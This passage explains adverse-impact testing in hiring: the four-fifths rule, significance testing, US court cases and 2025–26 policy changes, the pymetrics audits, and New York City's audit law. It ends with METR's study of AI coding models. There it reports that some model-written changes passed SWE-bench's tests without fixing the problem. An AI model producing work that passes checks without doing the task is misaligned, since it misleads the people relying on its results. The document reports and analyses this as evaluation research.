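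The agencies also expect anyone doing a validity study to investigate alternatives. Where two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. Suppose a written test and a work sample both correlate at about 0.3 with job performance, but the test has an impact ratio of 0.55 and the work sample has one of 0.75. The employer should choose the work sample, even though its ratio is still below four-fifths. The employer should also consider other ways of using the same test, such as a lower cut-off.

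Once an employer has made a reasonable effort to find alternatives and has shown that its test is valid, it can keep using the test until the evidence needs review. If someone presents a promising alternative in the meantime, the employer should investigate it. For an algorithm, the search for alternatives could include retraining on a different outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital risk score.

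### Why a fair total does not excuse an unfair step

Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" approach, agencies would usually ignore adverse impact in one step if the overall process had none. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether employers could also use this as a defence in court. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to supervisor in its welfare department to pass a written test, then chose among those who passed based on past performance, recommendations and seniority.

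| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees who had been working provisionally as supervisors failed the test and sued. The state replied that Black candidates had done better than white candidates overall.

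The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and promoting 11 other Black candidates did not help someone whom an unjustified test had eliminated. The dissenting judges thought the majority had confused two kinds of claim. In their view, disparate impact is about harm to a group, and Black candidates as a group had not been harmed.

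After *Teal*, an employer that monitors only the final result may have a good chance of avoiding federal enforcement but can still lose a private lawsuit. Checking each step separately can miss a disparity in the final result, because the steps' impact ratios multiply. If a résumé filter and an interview each have an impact ratio of 0.85 for the same group, the overall ratio is about 0.72, which is below four-fifths although each step meets the rule.

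The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added an exception to the requirement that workers identify a particular practice. If workers can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the process as one practice. This could matter for an AI model that combines hundreds of facts about an applicant into one score.

### The arithmetic, and where it misleads

The impact ratio is simply the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. It does not show whether chance could explain the difference. A common check is the two-proportion z-test:

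z = (pA − pB) / √(p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB))

Here pA and pB are the two selection rates, nA and nB are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone combined. If the two groups had the same underlying chance of selection, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 7 of 20 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the combined rate is 57 of 120, or 47.5%. The denominator of z is √(0.475 × 0.525 × 0.06), or about 0.122. Dividing the 0.15 difference in rates by it gives a z of about 1.2. The table compares this result with two others.

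| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | 11 |
| 9,800 of 10,000 | 9,600 of 10,000 | 0.98 | 8 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but one more successful applicant from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.80. If both groups had a 50% chance of selection, group B's rate would still fall below four-fifths of group A's about one time in five. But the lack of significance doesn't show that the groups had equal chances. If the true chances were 50% and 35%, a sample this small would also produce a significant result only about one time in five. An exact test is safer than the z-test with numbers this small, because the z-test relies on an approximation. For small samples, the Guidelines let agencies consider a longer period or results from similar employers. If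 the same pattern continued for three years, z would reach 2.1.

The large employer passes the rule, even though chance can't plausibly explain the gap. It would have selected 800 more people from group B if it had selected them at group A's rate. Under the Guidelines, a gap that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Practical significance is necessary because, with enough applicants, almost any difference is statistically significant.

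The third employer has a ratio close to 1, but group B's failure rate is 4%, double group A's 2%. The ratio depends on whether the employer counts passes or failures, but the size of z does not. When 98% of group A pass, group B's pass rate has to fall below 78.4% to breach the four-fifths rule, and by then its members fail almost eleven times as often as group A's. The rule is therefore poor at detecting disparities in systems that reject few people, such as an identity check or a fraud filter.

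Whether a test passes the rule also depends on its cut-off score. The next table assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread and group B's average is one standard deviation lower.

| Share of group A passing | Share of group B passing | Impact ratio | Group B's failure rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| 84% | 50% | 0.59 | 3.1 |
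| 98% | 84% | 0.86 | 7.0 |

Lowering the cut-off raises the impact ratio but makes the disparity in failure rates look worse. Which figure matters more depends on the decision. An employer offering a few desirable jobs should probably look mainly at who gets them, whereas a licensing board that passes nearly everyone should look at who fails. The monitor should report all the counts, since a ratio alone doesn't show the sample size or the overall pass rate.

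Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A company that tests 200 jobs at the 5% level should expect about ten significant results every year, even if none of its procedures favours anyone. It would do better to treat each result as a reason to investigate, and to look for gaps that recur.

### When the ratio becomes a target

In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), Watkins, McKenna and Chen criticised AI researchers for mistaking one part of the legal process for all of it. The rule helps agencies decide which employers to examine. Disparate impact is a legal claim with several stages, and an employer with a low ratio can win by proving that its procedure is job-related and necessary for the business. Popular fairness software nevertheless calls the ratio "disparate impact" and uses 0.8 as the boundary between fair and unfair. Developers have applied that boundary to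 decisions unrelated to hiring.

An impact ratio below 0.8 is supposed to prompt someone to check whether the test predicts job performance. Software that adjusts a model until the ratio reaches 0.8 bypasses that check. As an extreme example, take the test in the table above, with a cut-off that passes half of group A, and suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.30 with job performance within each group. A developer could make the groups' scores look more alike by adding random numbers to everyone's scores. Enough noise would raise the impact ratio from 0.32 to 0.80, but it would also reduce the correlation to about 0.08, making the test nearly useless.

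Few developers would deliberately make a test less accurate to improve its four-fifths ratio, but removing every input that differs between groups can have that effect if some of those inputs predict performance. Setting a different pass mark for each group would preserve more of the test's accuracy, but Congress banned that for employment tests in 1991, after the dispute over the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). A developer can lawfully look for a better predictor or a less biased measure of job performance, and then has to check the new version's validity as well as its ratio.

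### The government's case against the Guidelines

US policy began to change in 2025. In January the EEOC removed guidance from its website on how to check hiring software and AI for adverse impact. In April President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies not to enforce laws against practices that have discriminatory effects, often unintended, as Shepardson reported in *US transportation agency rescinds 'disparate impact' civil rights regulation*. In August the Justice Department ended a 1981 court decree that had required the government to get permission before using tests in federal hiring.

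On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. An employer whose test has a low impact ratio may be liable even if it did not intend to exclude anyone. It can face an expensive validation study and perhaps a lawsuit, or avoid both by making sure it hires enough people from each group. Hiring this way may be easier, but it means treating applicants differently because of their race, which Title VII also forbids.

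*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is an example of this pressure. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant, and 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed. The impact ratio was 0.54, but z was 1.93, just short of the usual threshold. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit from Black firefighters, then lost a lawsuit brought by white and Hispanic firefighters. The Supreme Court ruled that a statistical gap alone didn't justify throwing out the results. The city would have needed strong evidence that the exam wasn't job-related or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

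The department's opinion would also make tests much easier to defend. An employer would only have to show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it helps serve a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome, and identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. The department lists aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores among the practices that would not make employers liable merely because groups have different results.

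Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the dispute, sets out their objections. They argue that Title VII has never been only about motive, because since 1964 it has banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also argue that the Supreme Court has repeatedly applied the rules on intentional discrimination and disparate impact together. They object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and that it offers no evidence that the usual interpretation pushes employers into race-based decisions.

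They also object to the opinion's presumption that selection procedures are job-related, which would limit liability to practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". They warn that employers could then use AI screening tools without validating them, when disparate-impact law is one of the few things that make employers check such tools.

*Ricci* shows that the pressure the government describes is real, and the Guidelines add to it by letting an employer remove adverse impact instead of validating the test. But the case doesn't show how common such decisions are, and the majority dealt with the problem without abolishing disparate-impact liability. The government's argument is stronger against using a ratio as a target than against measuring it. The proposed standard would also remove much of the reason to do a validity study, because nearly any test has a plausible connection with a job,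 even if its scores have almost no correlation with performance.

### What has changed and what remains in force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees hiring for the federal civil service, responded by removing references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. The change took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use professionally developed, job-related procedures based on sound job analysis. OPM therefore kept the duty to validate but dropped the rules that made it depend on group differences.

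*The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a larger change that the EEOC is planning in two parts. The EEOC intends to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw the guidance on adverse impact and validation from January 2027. A separate proposal would end the record-keeping requirements after a period of public comment. By October the EEOC had sent the main withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In early December there was no sign that it had issued the final rule, so the Guidelines appear to remain in place.

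The commission also wants to stop collecting the annual reports that large employers have had to file since 1966 on the race and sex of their staff. It approved that proposal two to one in July, as Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. The reports don't cover applicants, so no one can calculate an impact ratio from them, but the EEOC has used them to decide where to look for discrimination.

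Title VII is still in force. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into the statute, which requires an employer whose practice causes a disparity to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Workers can still sue, and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts. If the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, employers will lose an official method of proving their case, but judges may still find that method persuasive.

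State and local laws add further risks. California's rules on automated hiring systems, which took effect in October 2025, require employers to keep data from those systems for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools.

The National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep their validation records and continue analysing their data, but through lawyers so that the analysis stays confidential. This is sensible for a company that might be sued, but it means that applicants and outside researchers may never learn what the monitoring found.

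## AI hiring tools in use: pymetrics and New York City's audit law

Pymetrics, which used online games to screen job applicants for large employers, gave a team of independent university researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could make them remove confidential information but could not veto their findings. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Every racial group studied passed the four-fifths rule when the researchers pooled all the recommendations, but many positions failed it when they checked each one separately.

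### How the games became a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics also collected results from at least 50 current employees in the role. It trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups, to tell these employees apart from random profiles in its database. The classifier then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. Pymetrics recommended people who scored above 0.5, although some clients preferred three or five tiers. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the cutoff. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so a recruiter probably never looked at most of those below the cutoff.

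This method resembles a concurrent validation study because it tests current staff. But a validation study checks whether scores separate better workers from worse ones in the same job, while this classifier was trained to separate a company's employees from people in general. Suppose a bank's analysts are mostly recent graduates who play the games quickly. The classifier may score quick players higher even if quick analysts do no better work than slow ones.

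### What pooling hid

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and its selection rate was significantly lower than the highest group's. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
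|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 75 of 883 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 136 of 772 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 46 of 748 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 17 of 877 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The last column uses the corrected results. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants were a tenth of those checked but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants' recommendation rate for these positions had matched that of the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

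A pooled impact ratio can easily hide low ratios for a few jobs. Suppose a vendor screens for ten jobs with equal numbers of applicants and recommends 60% of white applicants for each. It recommends 60% of Black applicants for nine of the jobs and 30% for the tenth. The tenth job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.95.

Pooling similar jobs can also hide adverse impact in individual positions. Across computing and mathematical jobs, Black applicants had a combined impact ratio of 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although one in six of those positions had adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with combined ratios below the threshold, at 0.65 for Black applicants (eight positions) and 0.79 for Asian applicants (ten positions).

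The combined ratios for occupations, unlike the pooled ones in the table, seem to compare each group with whichever group did best in each position. This method gives Black applicants an overall ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.90, and white applicants 0.96 instead of 1. Auditors who report an "aggregate impact ratio" should therefore explain how they calculated it.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

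Anyone who checks 772 positions will find some significant gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this by using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms among the results it flags. Each test starts with a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups had equal chances. The correction then works like this:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
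2. Give each one a limit of 5% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and flag that result and every one ranked above it.

Here is an example with ten invented positions:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
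| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

Six results are significant at the usual 5% level, and four remain significant after the correction. Only two would remain significant under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests and applies the resulting limit of 0.005 to each. This method makes even one false alarm unlikely, which is useful if each alarm leads to a lawsuit but probably too cautious if it only prompts a closer look.

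With the correction, only about 4 of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants in the pymetrics data should be false alarms. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the researchers compared each group with the most successful group, which they could identify only after seeing the results. If four groups of equal size have equal chances, a given group will fall significantly below the best of the others about 6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a comparison chosen in advance. But even before the correction, positions were nine times as likely to show adverse impact against Black applicants as against white ones, and chance alone can't plausibly explain that difference.

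Some of the 54 positions that the correction removed from the list probably had real gaps but too few applicants to prove it. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC could investigate any employer with a position that fails the ordinary test.

### Testing every month

Testing one position repeatedly causes the same problem. Suppose an employer checks each month's new applicants at the 5% level, and the tool treats everyone equally. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the employer instead retests all the data collected so far each month, the chance is lower because the tests share data. It is about 20% after twelve tests, but it keeps rising for as long as the testing continues.

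The employer could divide 5% by twelve and use a level of about 0.4% each month. This brings the chance of a false alarm during the year back to about 5%, but it makes real problems harder to detect. Suppose the tool recommends 50% of one group and 40% of another, and 200 people from each group apply every month. A test at the 5% level has a 52% chance of detecting the gap in a given month. At the stricter level the chance is about 19%, so the employer would need about five months on average, instead of two, to notice the problem.

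The employer could also treat one significant month as a warning and act only if the next month is significant too. The chance of two false alarms in a row during a year is less than 3%. The employer should choose its rule before seeing any results, because otherwise it could switch to whichever rule lets it ignore an unwelcome one.

### Applicants who fail everywhere

Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for any other position they applied to within 330 days. An applicant whose style of play scored poorly on one classifier could therefore be turned down by many employers. Some employers also shared a classifier without applicants knowing, and Bommasani and colleagues found 42 classifiers that more than one company used.

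The researchers looked for systemic rejection, their term for cases where pymetrics recommended an applicant for none of the positions they had applied to. It happened to 10% of people who had applied to four positions. If pymetrics had rejected 41.8% of applicants for each position independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Systemic rejection also exceeded a more careful baseline, based on the actual positions' rejection rates, at every number of applications. Among the 522 people who had applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, were recommended for none. Of all applicants, 84% had applied only once.

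An employer can't discover this by checking its own records, since it sees only one rejection per person. Comparing selection rates by race can also miss it, because two companies that each reject 40% of every group will pass the four-fifths rule whether they reject the same people or different ones.

The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its classifiers. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had applied for. Under that limit, a person needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

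It is less clear how much of this comes from using a single vendor, because employers who made their own decisions would also tend to reject the same applicants if some were less qualified. To address this, the researchers looked at an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, and found that its rejections closely matched the independent baseline. However, that experiment used résumés designed to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every company to reject. This makes it a poor guide to what happens when real people apply to employers with different screening methods. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through tools from several vendors.

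### Missing race data and unknown job performance

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, because they had to drop positions with too little data and could not count many affected applicants. For any single position, though, the missing answers could bias the ratio in either direction. If Black applicants who did badly were the least likely to report their race, the true ratio would be lower than the measured one.

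The data also came from many countries. London was the most common city among applicants who gave a location, so American law would not cover many of these decisions. The researchers didn't know how employers used the recommendations or whom they hired.

Most importantly, they had no measure of job performance, so they can't tell whether the classifiers picked good employees or whether the people who failed everywhere would have done the jobs badly. Some of the adverse impact they found may therefore have been lawful.

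### Why an earlier audit found no problem

Pymetrics had already passed an outside audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from Northeastern University examined the company's code and data in summer 2020. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings, and several Pymetrics employees co-authored the article.

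The auditors found that pymetrics did test each classifier against the four-fifths rule before release. The classifiers did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors tried to get a biased classifier past the tests by feeding in manipulated employee data, but failed. The software would not have stopped a careless data scientist from skipping the tests, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. In the audit team's report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues stated that pymetrics had passed, subject to limits on what the audit covered.

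Both studies can be right because pymetrics tested each classifier before release on past players, who could be quite different from the people who later applied for a particular job. This reference set typically had more than 10,000 players, chosen so that each group was equally represented. Suppose a classifier rewards risk-taking, and the groups in the reference set take similar risks. If a trading job then attracts white applicants who take more risks than the Black applicants, the classifier will pass the test before release but fail it in use.

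Pymetrics said it also retested classifiers on real applicants, but the auditors had agreed not to examine that process. They also didn't examine whether the games predicted job performance, which they said was beyond their capabilities as computer scientists. So after two unusually detailed studies of the company, outsiders still don't know how well its tests worked.

### What Local Law 144 asks for

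New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to make audits of such tools routine, and has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, bars employers from using a tool if its last audit is more than a year old.

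New York City's audit law requires an independent auditor to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the sample's median. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

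The median can be a misleading cut-off. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread and averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. The impact ratio is 0.85 at the median, but 0.70 if the employer interviews only the top 10%.

The law also doesn't require evidence that the scores predict job performance, so a tool that scored people at random would do very well in the audit. The Uniform Guidelines use selection rates to decide which employers must validate their tests. The city adopted the comparison of selection rates but not the validation requirement. This makes a yearly audit much easier, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for outcomes. The law is mainly meant to inform applicants and encourage employers to choose fairer tools, but applicants also have an interest in whether a tool is accurate.

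The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that some audits used fake scores from a random-number function, which provide no information about the tool.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. The researchers call this null compliance, because outsiders can't tell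 an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that would be much more expensive. The published audits therefore probably show better results than average.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each report they examined had about 30 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 70% of reports would contain at least one such ratio.

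Missing data makes even the good ratios hard to trust. Suppose an audit includes 200 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 100, and the white selection rate is 55%. The impact ratio is 0.91. Now suppose the tool also scored 100 people whose race is unknown. If all of them were Black and none were selected, the Black selection rate would be 100 of 300 and the ratio would be 0.61. If all of them were Black and selected, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure drops to 28% if the people with missing data are divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

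The law also permits the pooling that hid the problem at pymetrics. An auditor may combine data from different jobs and from several employers that use the same tool. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. An applicant reading one of these audits can't tell how much of the data came from the company they are applying to. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to combine all the data. Using that method, pymetrics could have reported its ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without mentioning the 82 positions.

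Auditors can also choose which period to analyze. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let them leave out some historical data if they disclose the omission. An auditor who tries several periods may find one in which the ratio exceeds 0.8 by chance, so repeated testing here can produce a false pass instead of the usual false alarm.

### How the city enforced it

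In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The city relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department.

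Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. They report that the city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The accepted recommendations include closer reviews and monitoring of the yearly deadline. The city declined to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

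The city also said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't very reassuring, because applicants rarely know whether a tool screened them or whether the law covers that tool. The law was still in effect in late August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### California's rules and *Mobley v. Workday*

California's rules on automated hiring apply the state's existing ban on discrimination to automated tools, and can treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent. Unlike New York's law, they don't require a yearly audit or published ratios. If someone sues, though, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers therefore have more reason to test well than they do under New York's law, which mainly gives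 them a reason to produce a document.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, a job applicant is suing a hiring-software vendor directly. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. In July 2024 the judge allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. A case against a vendor could give a court access to records from many employers at once, the kind of data needed to find out whether the same people are failing everywhere.

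## Code that passes the benchmark and code that maintainers would merge

When a company picks an AI model to write its code, the model is the job candidate and a coding benchmark is the entrance test. One sensible criterion is whether the maintainers of a software project, who decide what goes into it, would accept the model's work. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared five models' benchmark scores with their acceptance rates. The benchmark scores averaged about 24 percentage points higher, even after METR allowed for maintainers' inconsistency.

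### How METR ran the comparison

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task is a real problem that a programmer fixed. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and proposes a change. A program then runs tests the model hasn't seen, some to check that the problem is fixed and others to check that everything else still works.

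Programmers call a proposed change a pull request, or PR, and maintainers "merge" the ones they accept. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The study went like this:

1. METR collected changes that the five models had written for 95 tasks from these three projects, and uploaded them to private copies of the projects.
2. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these changes on GitHub, the website where they normally do such work. METR did not tell them who had written each one.
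3. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being acceptable.
4. They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which the projects had really merged.
5. METR counted changes that failed the automated tests as ones that maintainers would reject.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Some of the rejected human fixes were near misses, since maintainers rated about 85% of all the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

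The average gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance was 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have accepted their code on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because 47 human fixes are too few to estimate the baseline precisely. The baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's published margin of error does not include this uncertainty, but the gap would still be large at either end of that range.

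METR also found that, from one model to the next, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is much weaker, because it shrinks and loses statistical significance when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

### What the maintainers objected to

Some of the rejected code had passed every test but didn't fix the problem, or broke something else in the project. Other changes worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had a similar acceptance rate to 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker than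 the Claude models in that respect.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Clearer instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

The reviews were also somewhat artificial. Maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, and may have recognised old fixes or guessed which code came from an AI. But METR asked them to ignore whether a change came with its own tests, which made the models' code easier to accept.

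Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was the newest model in the study. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The acceptance rates are therefore out of date, and the gap may have widened or narrowed.

### A wrong level can go with a right ranking

A benchmark that overstates every model's performance by the same amount can still rank the models correctly, just as the military's faulty conversion table kept recruits in the right order. The table below shows two scenarios for five hypothetical models, whose benchmark scores are the same in both.

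| Model | Benchmark score | Accepted in world 1 | Accepted in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 16% | 36% |
| B | 50% | 26% | 46% |
| C | 60% | 36% | 26% |
| D | 70% | 46% | 41% |
| E | 80% | 56% | 31% |

The average gap is 24 points in both worlds. In world 1, the correlation between benchmark scores and acceptance is 1, so a company that picks the top scorer gets the best model. In world 2, the correlation is −0.3, and the same company gets E, although maintainers would accept B's code 50% more often than E's.

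So the average gap matters to someone forecasting how much programming AI can take over, but a buyer can't use it to judge whether the top-scoring model is the right one. METR similarly says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models.

### Five models are too few

METR's data allow a rough check on the ranking. METR estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. It made one estimate using the automated tests and another using maintainers' decisions.

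| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The correlation between the two sets of time horizons is 0.63. Dropping GPT-5 raises it to 0.90, and dropping Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowers it to 0.46. With five models, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.97, so the data are compatible with a benchmark that ranks models almost perfectly or tends to rank them in reverse. The time horizons are also uncertain, because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length.

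Even that interval assumes the five models are independent, but four came from one company and probably share much of their training data and methods. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, so almost any two measures will correlate across a year or more of releases. A buyer choosing among this month's models is comparing a much narrower range of ability, and the correlation within that range could be far lower.

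In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. To account for related models, they calculated margins of error by resampling whole families instead of single models. Model rankings from benchmarks meant to measure different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, were often about as similar as rankings from benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. A coding benchmark may therefore predict performance on coding work partly because it identifies generally capable models.

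That general signal can still be useful. *PACE* (2026), a paper on predicting agents' results from cheaper tests, cites several meta-analyses in which combined benchmark scores predicted how people rated models' answers. But whether people like an answer is a different criterion from whether maintainers would accept a change to their project.

### Do rankings survive a change of setting?

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose ranking AI agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark's own tasks and their ranks on new ones. They work mainly with AssetOpsBench, where agents deal with industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps. They suggest three tests:

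- Split the benchmark at random and see whether the ranking on one part holds on the other. This is the easiest test, so passing it proves little.
- Rank agents on some types of equipment and check the ranking on another type.
- Reword the requests, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details, and see whether the ranking changes.

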